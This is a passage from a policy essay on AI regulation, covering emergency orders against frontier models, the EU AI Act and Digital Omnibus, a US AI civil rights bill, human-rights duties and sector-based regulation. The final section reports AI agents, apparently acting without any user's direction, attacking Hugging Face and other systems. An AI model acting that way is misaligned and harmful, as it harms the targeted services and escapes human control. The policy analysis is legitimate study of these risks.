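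A judge need not be slow, because federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. A judge would have more difficulty assessing technical evidence about an event that will probably not happen. A 1% chance of a pandemic is a very good reason to stop a release, but the developer's lawyer could truthfully tell the court that the model was 99% likely not to cause one. Anthropic's draft would work badly for such risks unless it required judges to consider the size of the harm as well as its probability.

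A statute could borrow a compromise from American surveillance law, which lets the Attorney General authorise wiretaps on suspected foreign agents immediately in an emergency but requires an application to a court within seven days. Under the same rule for AI, the Commerce Department would have had to apply to a court by 19 June, 11 days before it withdrew its controls. Officials could still act as quickly as they need to, and a company would not have to wait for a final order to have a judge examine the case. The judge might still defer heavily to officials, as the appeals court in Washington did over the Pentagon's designation, but the department would have to produce its evidence.

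Congress could also define "imminent" more carefully. If it meant that an attack was about to happen, officials could not stop a company from publishing the weights of a model that terrorists might use two years later. A better test would be whether officials would lose their last good chance to prevent the harm if they waited for the ordinary process. That would cover the publication of dangerous weights, but not a flaw in a hosted model that the developer could fix next week with little risk in the meantime.

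### Keeping other agencies out

The bill makes section 8 the only way any federal officer, including the President, may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, officials could avoid the section's procedures by using another law. A developer could sue to block an order that broke this rule. Anthropic's draft would similarly bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model, according to Politico.

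The FRONTIER Act's clause depends on the government's reason for acting, which leaves a large gap. Export controls exist partly to keep technology from foreign intelligence services, and the bill does not include espionage among its routes to catastrophe. In June, Lutnick's letter cited laws on technology with intelligence uses, and he later referred to "diversion risks". Had the FRONTIER Act been in force, he could have issued the same order and said that section 8 did not apply. Anthropic would have had to prove that fear of a catastrophic cyberattack was a substantial part of his real reason. The clause also would not block the Pentagon's supply chain designation, because that rested on a dispute about military use.

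Congress could close part of the gap by applying the statute to any order that effectively withdraws a frontier model from general use, whatever the stated reason. Ordinary export licences for particular buyers could continue. Security officials would object that they sometimes need broad restrictions for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. They may be right, but they could still follow the same rules on written reasons, expiry and hearings.

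Giving the Commerce Secretary sole power to act also has a drawback, because no other department can step in if the Secretary is sceptical about AI risk or too close to a developer. The AI Kill Switch Act has no exclusivity clause, so it would provide a second route to an order. If Congress passed both bills as written, the courts would have to decide whether Homeland Security could still act when an incident also pointed to an imminent catastrophe.

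### Classified evidence and reports to Congress

The government's best evidence may be an intercepted message or a report from a spy. At a section 8 hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information on which he relied, and the section makes no exception for classified material. He would have to show the company the classified evidence, assuming its staff had clearances, or make his case without it. This rule protects the developer, but it could stop officials from acting on warnings that only an intelligence agency can provide.

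A judge could read the secret evidence alone, but then nobody would point out its mistakes. Britain uses special advocates in some security cases. These security-cleared lawyers see the secret evidence and argue against the government, but they generally cannot discuss that evidence with the person they are helping. In an AI case, the advocate would also need a cleared technical expert, because a lawyer is unlikely to notice that a test result is weak. The developer could receive a summary identifying the fault to fix.

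Reports to Congress provide another check when the public can't see the evidence. Section 8 would require the Secretary to send Congress a copy of each order and its basis within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. He would also have to report on his use of the power at least every six months. In the June case, Congress would have had the order by 15 June. The public would have had to wait, because the Secretary must publish final orders and decisions to rescind, but not provisional orders. The AI Kill Switch Act also requires a report to Congress after each order, but it sets no deadline.

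Members of Congress cannot lift an order themselves, but they can question the Secretary in a hearing and cut his budget. They also need people who can judge the evidence. Under section 8, the reports go to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers, but not to the intelligence committees, whose staff handle classified evidence every day.

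## The case for a law built on rights

In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many to repay money they could not afford. It had used a risk-scoring model to select some of the claims it investigated, and the model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Neither a security-centred law nor a catastrophe-centred one would have helped these families, because the case involved no foreign enemy and no single incident that killed 50 people.

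Supporters of a rights-based approach think AI law should start with the people whom companies and public bodies use AI to judge. In their view, these organisations owe each person fair treatment, and treating thousands of people well doesn't excuse an injustice to one.

Supporters also stress that the harm is already happening. In *From Principles to Policy*, testimony to a House committee for the consumer group Public Citizen, Branch (2025) listed automated discrimination, workplace surveillance and large-scale fraud among harms that are "no longer speculative". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which worked with Democrats in Congress on an AI civil rights bill, traces the discrimination to training data. In a release from the Office of Representative Pramila Jayapal, it says that most AI tools learn from data shaped by generations of segregation and can reproduce those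 patterns as if they were normal. Rules for such harms are easier to write because lawmakers can examine what went wrong, though this doesn't show that the present harms are larger than the future ones.

A law built on rights also lets people complain or sue without waiting for an official to act. This matters most when officials are the wrongdoers, as in the Netherlands. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, leaves enforcement mainly to officials.

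Human rights bodies, as well as people who fear human extinction, have asked for a pause on AI. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until adequate safeguards were in place.

### Emergencies and the rights they suspend

Some rights advocates also fear that a law justified by an emergency will damage the freedoms it is supposed to protect. The philosopher Mathias Risse's main example is China. His *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* describes Chinese data protection laws that resemble Europe's on paper but yield to "national security" and "social stability". These laws restrain companies, while the state keeps its access to citizens' data without independent oversight. Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020,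 and a court later used it to sentence the newspaper owner Jimmy Lai, then 78, to 20 years in prison.

Hong Kong is an extreme comparison. Beijing did not pass that law to make AI safe, and American courts can still rule against the executive, as Judge Lin did over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The comparison is a better argument against broad security powers than against a duty to test whether models can help with bioweapons. Branch criticises a milder American example. In late 2025 Republicans tried to add a block on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, with what Branch calls "the urgency of national defense as political cover", but Congress left the block out.

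Human rights treaties have their own rules for emergencies. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, lets a state suspend some rights when an officially proclaimed emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. A state may suspend the right to privacy under this rule, but not the right to life or the ban on torture. A legislature could hold emergency orders on AI to the same standard, and someone who believes the danger of catastrophe is real has little reason to object.

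### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act is the most developed law of this kind. It sorts AI into four tiers of risk (National Law Review, *EU AI Act Readiness*). The Act bans some practices and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. Companies that offer chatbots or make deepfakes mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI. Most other systems are in the bottom tier, where the Act adds very few requirements.

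The banned practices include social scoring, emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, most live facial recognition by police in public places, and the untargeted scraping of facial images, which was Clearview's business model. A regulator can act on a breach without first finding someone who has suffered a loss. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These bans are the closest the Act comes to strict priority, although several have exceptions.

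The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, along with hiring, credit scoring, border control and others. The developer of the hospital triage tool in the second test case would therefore have to check the tool's training data for bias, document how it works, and design it so that staff can supervise and override it.

A public hospital, or a private one providing a public service, would also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using the tool. The hospital would write down what it will use the tool for and how often, which groups of patients the tool will affect, what specific harm they might suffer, who will supervise the tool, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how patients can complain. It would then notify the national regulator. A conscientious hospital would test at this stage whether the tool underrates the symptoms of one ethnic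 group, but nobody has to approve the assessment before the hospital starts using the tool, so a careless hospital could write only generalities.

Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a regulator, but the regulator only has to take the complaint into account. In Germany the regulator is the Federal Network Agency, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). A patient could also demand an explanation of a decision that seriously affected her. But the Act gives her no right to damages, so she would have to seek compensation under discrimination, data protection or product liability law. In form, the Act is mostly a product safety law that adds fundamental rights to the things a product must not harm.

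Companies will look for ways out of the high-risk tier, and an obvious one is to have a person sign off on whatever the system recommends. Legal 500 reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidance, a hiring tool's classification depends on how much it influences the decision, so a recruiter who routinely approves its ranking does not take it out of the tier.

Risse thinks the EU takes human rights in AI more seriously than the other two major powers do, but he sees two large weaknesses. The Act still permits risky uses in policing and migration, partly through its national security exemption. Europe also builds few of the most advanced models, so it has to regulate systems it did not design and does not fully control.

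### Large-scale risk in the same Act

Late in the negotiations, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about the level at which the Sanders bill's pause would begin. "Systemic risk" includes large-scale effects on fundamental rights as well as on public health and security. In practice, though, the emphasis is closer to the American one. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply singles out four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first three resemble the FRONTIER Act's routes to catastrophe.

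*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, published four months before the code, says that the Act does not directly address the risk of human extinction. The code has narrowed that gap by naming loss of control as a risk, but developers may choose other ways to comply with the Act. Although the Act leans towards rights, it already lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

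In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of those duties were due to begin, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. It also bans AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans apply from December, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

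| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers, and the duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing |
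| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts |

The postponement has reversed the Act's apparent priorities. The Commission can already enforce the chapter that most resembles American frontier laws, while the duties that would protect a job applicant or a hospital patient will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Legal 500 reports that legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national regulators. They chose fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still unfinished. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the Omnibus, but for changing too little. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly delay its requirements.

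The delay could last much longer than 16 months for the people these systems assess. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore launch a biased CV filter in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years. Systems meant for public authorities get a later deadline instead of this open-ended exemption.

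The Omnibus also shows that rights can conflict. Checking whether a triage tool underrates one ethnic group's need for care requires data on patients' ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus widened the legal basis for using such data to detect bias. Legislators accepted some loss of privacy for the sake of equal treatment. Organising a law around rights does not settle which right should prevail, so legislators still have to make this kind of choice.

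### The American proposal

American civil rights groups have asked Congress for a law that is narrower than the EU Act but has stronger remedies. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke announced the latest version of the bill on 2 December 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would cover algorithms that make or assist decisions about jobs, housing, health care, credit, voting, policing and other important matters. It has no compute threshold, so it would apply to frontier models and also to simpler scoring formulas, provided they were complex enough to count as a computational technique comparable to AI.

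The bill bars companies from offering or using an algorithm that has an unjustified unequal effect on a protected group. Suppose two groups of patients have the same symptoms, and a triage tool marks 30% of one group as urgent but only 20% of the other. The company would have to show that whatever causes the gap is necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest, such as treating the sickest patients first. Even then, the company would lose if a different method could serve that interest with a smaller gap.

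Such cases are hard to win now. The ACLU of Oregon points out that people who sue over unequal effects need statistical proof, which companies can obstruct by calling their algorithms trade secrets. It adds that some civil rights laws don't let individuals bring these claims. The bill would let individuals sue. It also presumes that a court can treat the algorithm as a whole, so a patient would not have to identify the line of code or variable that caused the gap.

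Before releasing a system, a developer would have to consider whether any expected use could plausibly cause harm. If so, it would have to hire an independent auditor with no financial stake in the company beyond the fee. If not, it would file its reasons with the Federal Trade Commission. The developer would make this first judgement itself and would avoid paying for an audit if it found no plausible harm, so the rule's effectiveness would depend heavily on how often the commission checked.

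GBH's *Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that the bill would let people appeal an AI-based decision to a human. The bill would also leave states free to go further, according to Whitford's *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch* (2025).

The civil rights bill defines a "deployer" as someone who uses an algorithm for a commercial act. This probably excludes a police force that uses one to decide whom to watch, which is a surprising gap given the bill's purpose. The company that built the tool would still have duties as its developer.

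The Senate version went to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) page lists it as still pending there. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill lapses in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, so a new version could get a vote, but President Trump could veto it.

### Identifiable victims and early action

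One objection to rights-based law is that it needs a victim, and some dangerous acts do not have one yet. American law can apply this requirement strictly. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for this, because the bureau had not sent the others' files to any business. The same reasoning would certainly bar a claim based only on the risk that stolen model weights might one day help somebody build a weapon.

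Regulators can fill part of this gap. The European Commission can fine a developer without finding an injured person, and the Federal Trade Commission could do the same under the civil rights bill. Organisations can sometimes sue as well. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women who said their government was doing too little about climate change, although it rejected the claims of four individual members because none met its strict test for victim status. These solutions work, but they rely on officials or campaign groups instead of individuals, whose ability to seek a remedy themselves was much of the attraction of a rights-based law.

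Another objection is that rights law acts only after the harm. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law acknowledges on its *AI Civil Rights Act* page that people often learn of a harm too late, but says the bill focuses on prevention while keeping the right to sue. The audits and the EU's impact assessments support this answer for discrimination, but they would do much less to prevent a catastrophe. The American bill requires an assessment of expected uses, and no developer expects a customer to design a pathogen. Its definition of harm also concerns decisions about individuals, so it would not cover the release of a pathogen. The EU Act avoids this problem only because legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models.

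### From the right to life to a duty to regulate

The legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden try to bring rights and catastrophe together. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, they argue that international human rights law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI might cause human extinction, and experts disagree about how likely this is.
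2. Under the precautionary principle, states must not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible threats.
3. This principle has spread from environmental law to public health and dangerous technology, and is now a general principle of international law.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those from private companies.
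5. States must therefore regulate AI development, for example by licensing and supervising it.

The fourth step is essential because human rights treaties bind states and do not directly bind companies such as OpenAI. A state that lets a company endanger people can still break its own duty to protect them. Courts have applied this duty to natural disasters as well as human acts, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has extended it to serious cross-border environmental damage.

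The third step is much less secure. Many environmental treaties include precaution, and in 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states must apply it to greenhouse gas pollution of the oceans. But no treaty extends it to extinction from AI, and the best-known statement of the principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, concerns "environmental degradation". A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The scholar Arie Trouwborst, whom the article also cites, thinks that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment.

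Even where precaution applies, it may permit states to act without requiring them to. The three scholars acknowledge this weaker reading, which has better evidence behind it. World Trade Organization judges have accepted that a government may base a health measure on the views of a respected minority of scientists. A European government that restricted an American AI model could use that reasoning in a trade dispute, but the reasoning would not help a citizen force a reluctant government to regulate.

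The three also think it logical to require developers to understand their products' possible harm fully before selling them. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof does not have enough international support. In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case, the International Court of Justice declined to derive such a reversal from a precautionary approach. Taken literally, the requirement would also keep every large model off the market, since nobody fully understands any of them.

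### How far the duty to protect life reaches

Courts have used more than one test for threats to life. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned police protection for a family, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. The risk of extinction from a future superintelligence would fail that test. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* relies instead on cases about dangerous activities and on a 2018 commentary by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The committee says states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats, even if nobody dies.

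The article's main example of a distant threat is *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the committee considered danger from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The islanders who brought the case won on their rights to home and family life and to their culture, but lost on the right to life. The case therefore shows that the committee will hear a claim about a distant threat to life, but not that it will uphold one.

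The cases about dangerous activities are limited in a different way because they concern hazards that plainly existed. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, methane exploded at a rubbish tip beside a slum and killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned of that risk. In a 2025 ruling on toxic waste near Naples, the court went further and held that Italy had to protect residents even without scientific certainty about how the pollution had affected each one's health. In both places people were living next to the hazard, whereas experts still disagree about whether the hazard from superintelligence will exist.

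The argument therefore works better for less extreme dangers. Governments know that pathogens kill and that cyberattacks can shut down hospitals. If tests show that a model gives real help with either, a court could call the resulting deaths reasonably foreseeable without deciding whether AI will ever escape human control.

The article's reasoning about proportionality also has a gap. It argues that no scientific or military goal could justify extinction, which is surely right, and infers that states must take precautions. But developers today impose a risk of extinction, and a risk can be acceptable even when the outcome would not be, as with driving. Whether this risk is acceptable depends partly on how likely extinction is, which the right to life does not establish.

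If the duty exists, governments still have a wide choice of means. A state might satisfy it with Salib's safety plans or with a licensing system, so the argument is no basis for choosing between a light law and the Sanders ban. The duty also doesn't put mass death first, since the UN committee's list of threats to life includes traffic accidents, gun violence and hunger.

Enforcement would be weakest in the United States and China, where it matters most. The United States has ratified the Covenant but does not let individuals take complaints to the UN committee, and it declared on joining that people cannot rely on the treaty's rights directly in American courts. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The paper argues that the right to life is also customary law, which binds every state, but without a court to apply it, a binding rule works mainly by embarrassing the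 states that break it.

### Balancing rights against extinction

Critics can also argue that rights law cannot cope with stakes this large. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state could not use innocent passengers as a means of rescuing others, however many it might save. If courts also refused to compare numbers in AI cases, they might forbid a measure that would save everyone, but if they agreed to, eight billion lives multiplied by even a small probability could outweigh almost any right.

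The German airliner case is a poor guide to most AI safety rules, though, because those rules don't involve sacrificing anyone. A duty to test a model, guard its weights or report its escape costs a company money and somewhat limits its commercial freedom, which human rights law lets governments restrict for good reasons. The judges also left open what the state may do to stop an attack aimed at destroying the political community itself.

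Rights law is most useful where a safety measure intrudes on people. For example, a regulator might want developers to store every conversation and scan it for weapons research. A European court would ask whether a less intrusive method would work nearly as well. If developers could screen for requests about making pathogens more contagious and keep only those, the court could reject the blanket scheme without putting a value on extinction. The case is hard if only the blanket scheme would work, because existing human rights law gives judges very little help in weighing everyone's privacy against a small chance of extinction.

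## The case for regulating AI sector by sector

The EU AI Act covers hospital triage, hiring and credit scoring in a single statute. Supporters of a sector-based approach would leave each of these to the agencies that already regulate hospitals, employers or banks.

Supporters of regulating AI sector by sector argue mainly that the harm a model does depends on what people use it for. A model that writes to patients about parking is harmless, but the same model could kill someone if it decided how long patients wait for a doctor. An inspector could study the model for months without learning which job a hospital had given it. Supporters also think the law should set standards for results, whatever the tool, because a bad triage decision does the same harm whether it comes from a model, a printed checklist or a tired nurse.

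Existing agencies also know their fields. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example. A tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Someone who knows how hospitals treat sepsis is more likely to notice this than someone who knows how to train a frontier model. But an agency can also miss a problem in its own field. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the tool without a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before researchers at the University of Michigan exposed the failure.

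Supporters of sector-by-sector regulation disagree about how much new law is needed. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to regulate dangerous uses as they appear, as American regulators did when they introduced new trading halts after the "flash crash" of 2010. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. The International Center for Law and Economics, an American think tank wary of new regulation, wants to rely almost entirely on existing law. It argues that negligence, product liability, consumer and discrimination law already cover most AI harms, and that legislators should wait for evidence of a gap. Both camps can oppose the same frontier-model bill, but they would probably disagree about a rule requiring hospitals to test triage tools for bias before using them.

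### Resilience instead of control over models

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform society over decades, with people still in control, and they think its risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. They also doubt that developers can make a model safe against misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or from someone phishing for passwords, so a safeguard that blocks one will also block the other. Against phishing, they would rely mainly on email filters, browser warnings about fake websites, and staff training.

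They call this approach resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning the publication of model weights. They expect such limits to fail because the methods for building capable models are widely known and the costs keep falling. Limits would also make more of the economy depend on a few models, so a flaw in one could expose every product built on it.

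In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted much of their economic argument but not their view of the risks. He thought AI differs from earlier technologies because it can acquire dangerous abilities that its developers did not expect, and that this could justify extraordinary government action.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats a measure as more extraordinary if it acts before anyone has shown harm, burdens companies other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal process of government. A few weeks later, the Commerce Department issued an order against Anthropic's models that arguably did all three.

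Supporters of sector-by-sector regulation still favour some rules on AI developers. They accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they support transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. California's frontier AI law consists largely of such measures, so they have less reason to object to it than to licences and bans.

Because openly published models are only months behind the best closed ones, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions can provide only a few months' delay. The value of that delay depends on who is defending. Four months greatly helps a software company that can fix a flaw in a week, but does little for a hospital whose scanners run on an operating system that nobody updates any more, unless someone pays for new scanners. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that schools, hospitals and power grids need money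 for upgrades, but spending it takes time, which makes even a short delay more valuable.

Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. But that means taxpayers and hospitals would pay for defences against a danger that developers helped to create, and developers would have no new reason to reduce it. A levy on developers could cover some of the cost. The bigger obstacle may be political. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can give a company an order on his own.

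Someone can support policies for resilience without accepting that AI is a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that such policies may be right because AI is abnormal, so defenders must not fall behind attackers.

### Britain's sector regulators

Britain is the best-known test of the sector-based approach. In 2023 a Conservative government proposed that existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* praised this approach as "agile", and the Labour government elected in 2024 has kept most of it. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that regulators should deal with the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's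 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law applies whatever technique a system uses, and the government said in evidence published by UK Parliament that existing duties were the same for AI as for linear regression, a statistical method from the nineteenth century.

Later that month the technology secretary wrote to 19 regulators. According to Parallel Parliament, she asked each to publish a plan for safe AI innovation by May and then report every year on how its approach had helped innovation and growth. The minister mentioned no yearly report on harm, and a regulator that has to report only on growth may come to give growth more attention.

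Sector-by-sector regulation is furthest along in health and finance. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that in October the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a commission on medical AI. Because AI products can change after approval, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency will put more effort into monitoring them in use. In finance, the Treasury says existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Treasury is also considering whether to designate big AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties". Financial regulators could then set rules for the services those companies sell to banks, so a sector regulator can sometimes regulate AI suppliers as well as the firms that use them.

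Other fields have much weaker cover. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it. In evidence published by UK Parliament, an expert witness told MPs and peers that education regulators have no explicit remit over technology in schools. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It also objected that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. This is a serious problem for a use-based approach, because a hospital may be liable for a model it cannot inspect.

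Frontier models are the largest gap. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain has no legislative framework for their safety. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and it tests them only with the developers' consent. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* report, the committee wants a new regulator that could pause dangerous training and prohibit releases. It also wants digital rights and targeted rules for known risks, so its plan is closer to the layered approach than to a law centred on catastrophe.

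Ministers have moved some way towards the committee's position. In September a government spokesperson said nobody should assume that the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). But shortly before that, Narayan said at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

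On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that international principles should come before a national AI law. He hopes the G20 countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the government has set no timetable for its own bill. Britain therefore ended 2026 with sector rules for most uses of AI but no binding regime for companies that build frontier models.

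### American health, transport and finance

American agencies act at very different stages. The FDA reviews many medical AI products before sale, though Congress has exempted some software that only advises a doctor who can check the reasoning. Bank supervisors can examine a model while a bank is using it. A lender must tell rejected applicants its reasons, even if an algorithm made the decision.

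Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the road safety agency mostly acts after cars are on the road. In 2023, after the agency investigated Autopilot, Tesla recalled about two million cars to change the software. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, approves an aircraft's design before any airline can fly it. It also licenses pilots and sets maintenance rules.

Aviation is an awkward example for anyone who wants to regulate only the uses of AI. Aviation regulators inspect the aircraft itself because a design fault can kill 300 people before anyone can learn from it. Supporters of regulating only use can answer that an aircraft has one purpose and a general-purpose model has thousands, so nobody can test a model for all of them. That is true, but a regulator could still test for the few uses that might kill a great many people.

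### One model, three uses

Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose model. A software company builds a hospital triage tool on it, an employer uses the model to rank job applicants, and a man asks it how to make a virus spread more easily.

| Use | Who sees it first | When | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage | MHRA in Britain, usually the FDA in the United States | Before sale, if the tool needs their approval | Keep the tool off the market or remove it |
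| Hiring | Often a rejected applicant, who may then go to a court or regulator | After the employer has used it | Compensation, and in Britain a data protection fine |
| Help with a pathogen | The developer, if it hosts the model and monitors conversations | During the conversation, or never | The developer can close the account, and police can make an arrest if they find out |

Medical regulators classify software mainly by the purpose its seller claims for it. A company that sells a triage tool built on another developer's AI model therefore has to meet the rules for medical devices, but the model's developer does not, because it claims no medical purpose. If the developer updates the model, the tool may start ranking patients differently, and the regulator will depend on the seller to notice.

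Nobody has to approve the hiring tool. In Britain an applicant who suspects that software discriminated against her can bring a claim. The Information Commissioner's Office can also examine such tools without waiting for a complaint. In 2024 it audited suppliers of recruitment tools, found that some tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, and made nearly 300 recommendations. In the United States the federal employment regulator decided in 2025 to close complaints based only on unequal effects, after President Trump told agencies to give such cases less priority. Applicants can still sue, and that year a judge in California let older applicants bring a group claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. But the regulator's decision shows that an agency can stop enforcing part of a law that hasn't changed, which is a particular risk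 of relying on existing law alone.

No sector agency is responsible for the man with the virus. Both countries punish making biological weapons with up to life in prison, but the police have to learn of the plan first. If he has downloaded an open model to his own computer, even the developer won't see how he uses it. Catastrophe-centred laws try to close this gap by requiring the developer to assess, before release, whether its model would give someone like him useful help.

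### Defences outside the model

Supporters of resilience reply that the man still has to make the virus. He would probably order genetic material from a commercial supplier, which can compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Screening works equally well whether he learned the method from a model or a textbook. Kapoor and Narayanan also favour tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences.

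This is a good reply, but it depends on a legislature making screening compulsory, so anyone who wants little more than existing law cannot rely on it. British screening guidance published in October 2024 was voluntary, and an American framework of the same year applied through conditions on federal research money, so a buyer with private funds could choose a supplier that did not screen. Attackers may also find ways round the software. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that commercial screening tools had missed toxins redesigned with AI. After an update, the tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

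Security for hospitals, banks and power grids also helps protect against cyberattacks. According to TLT (2026), a law firm, Britain's financial regulator found that frontier AI is exposing weaknesses faster than many firms can respond, and that a firm's governance and human oversight mattered more than which model it used. In November 2026 attackers used AI tools against the department that pays British benefits. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that officials took services offline as a precaution, payments continued, and nobody found evidence of stolen personal data. That is roughly what resilience should look like, though the investigation was not yet finished.

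Criminal law deters people who fear prison, and a suicidal terrorist may not fear it. It is also hard to apply to developers. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online. The version that eventually passed applies only to people who knowingly aid a crime, and a developer would rarely know that its model was helping a stranger commit one.

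Even with these defences, there is still a case for a safeguard in the model. Suppose DNA screening stops 90 of every 100 people who try to make a dangerous virus, and a model's refusals would stop half of the 100. If the two work independently, five people would succeed instead of ten. The gain would be smaller if the people who can beat the screening can also get round the refusals, which is likely for skilled attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor call such refusals "brittle", but accept that they create some friction for casual attackers.

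### When there is no user

Loss of control is harder to regulate by sector because nobody may have chosen how the AI was used. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not working for a customer. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two other incidents that came to light later, involving the software library RubyGems in May and an Australian government health portal in June. A health regulator could ask the portal's operator about its security, but it could not stop a developer in California from running the agent again. Hacking laws generally apply only if a person meant to break in. The victims could sue for negligence if they knew whose agent was responsible.

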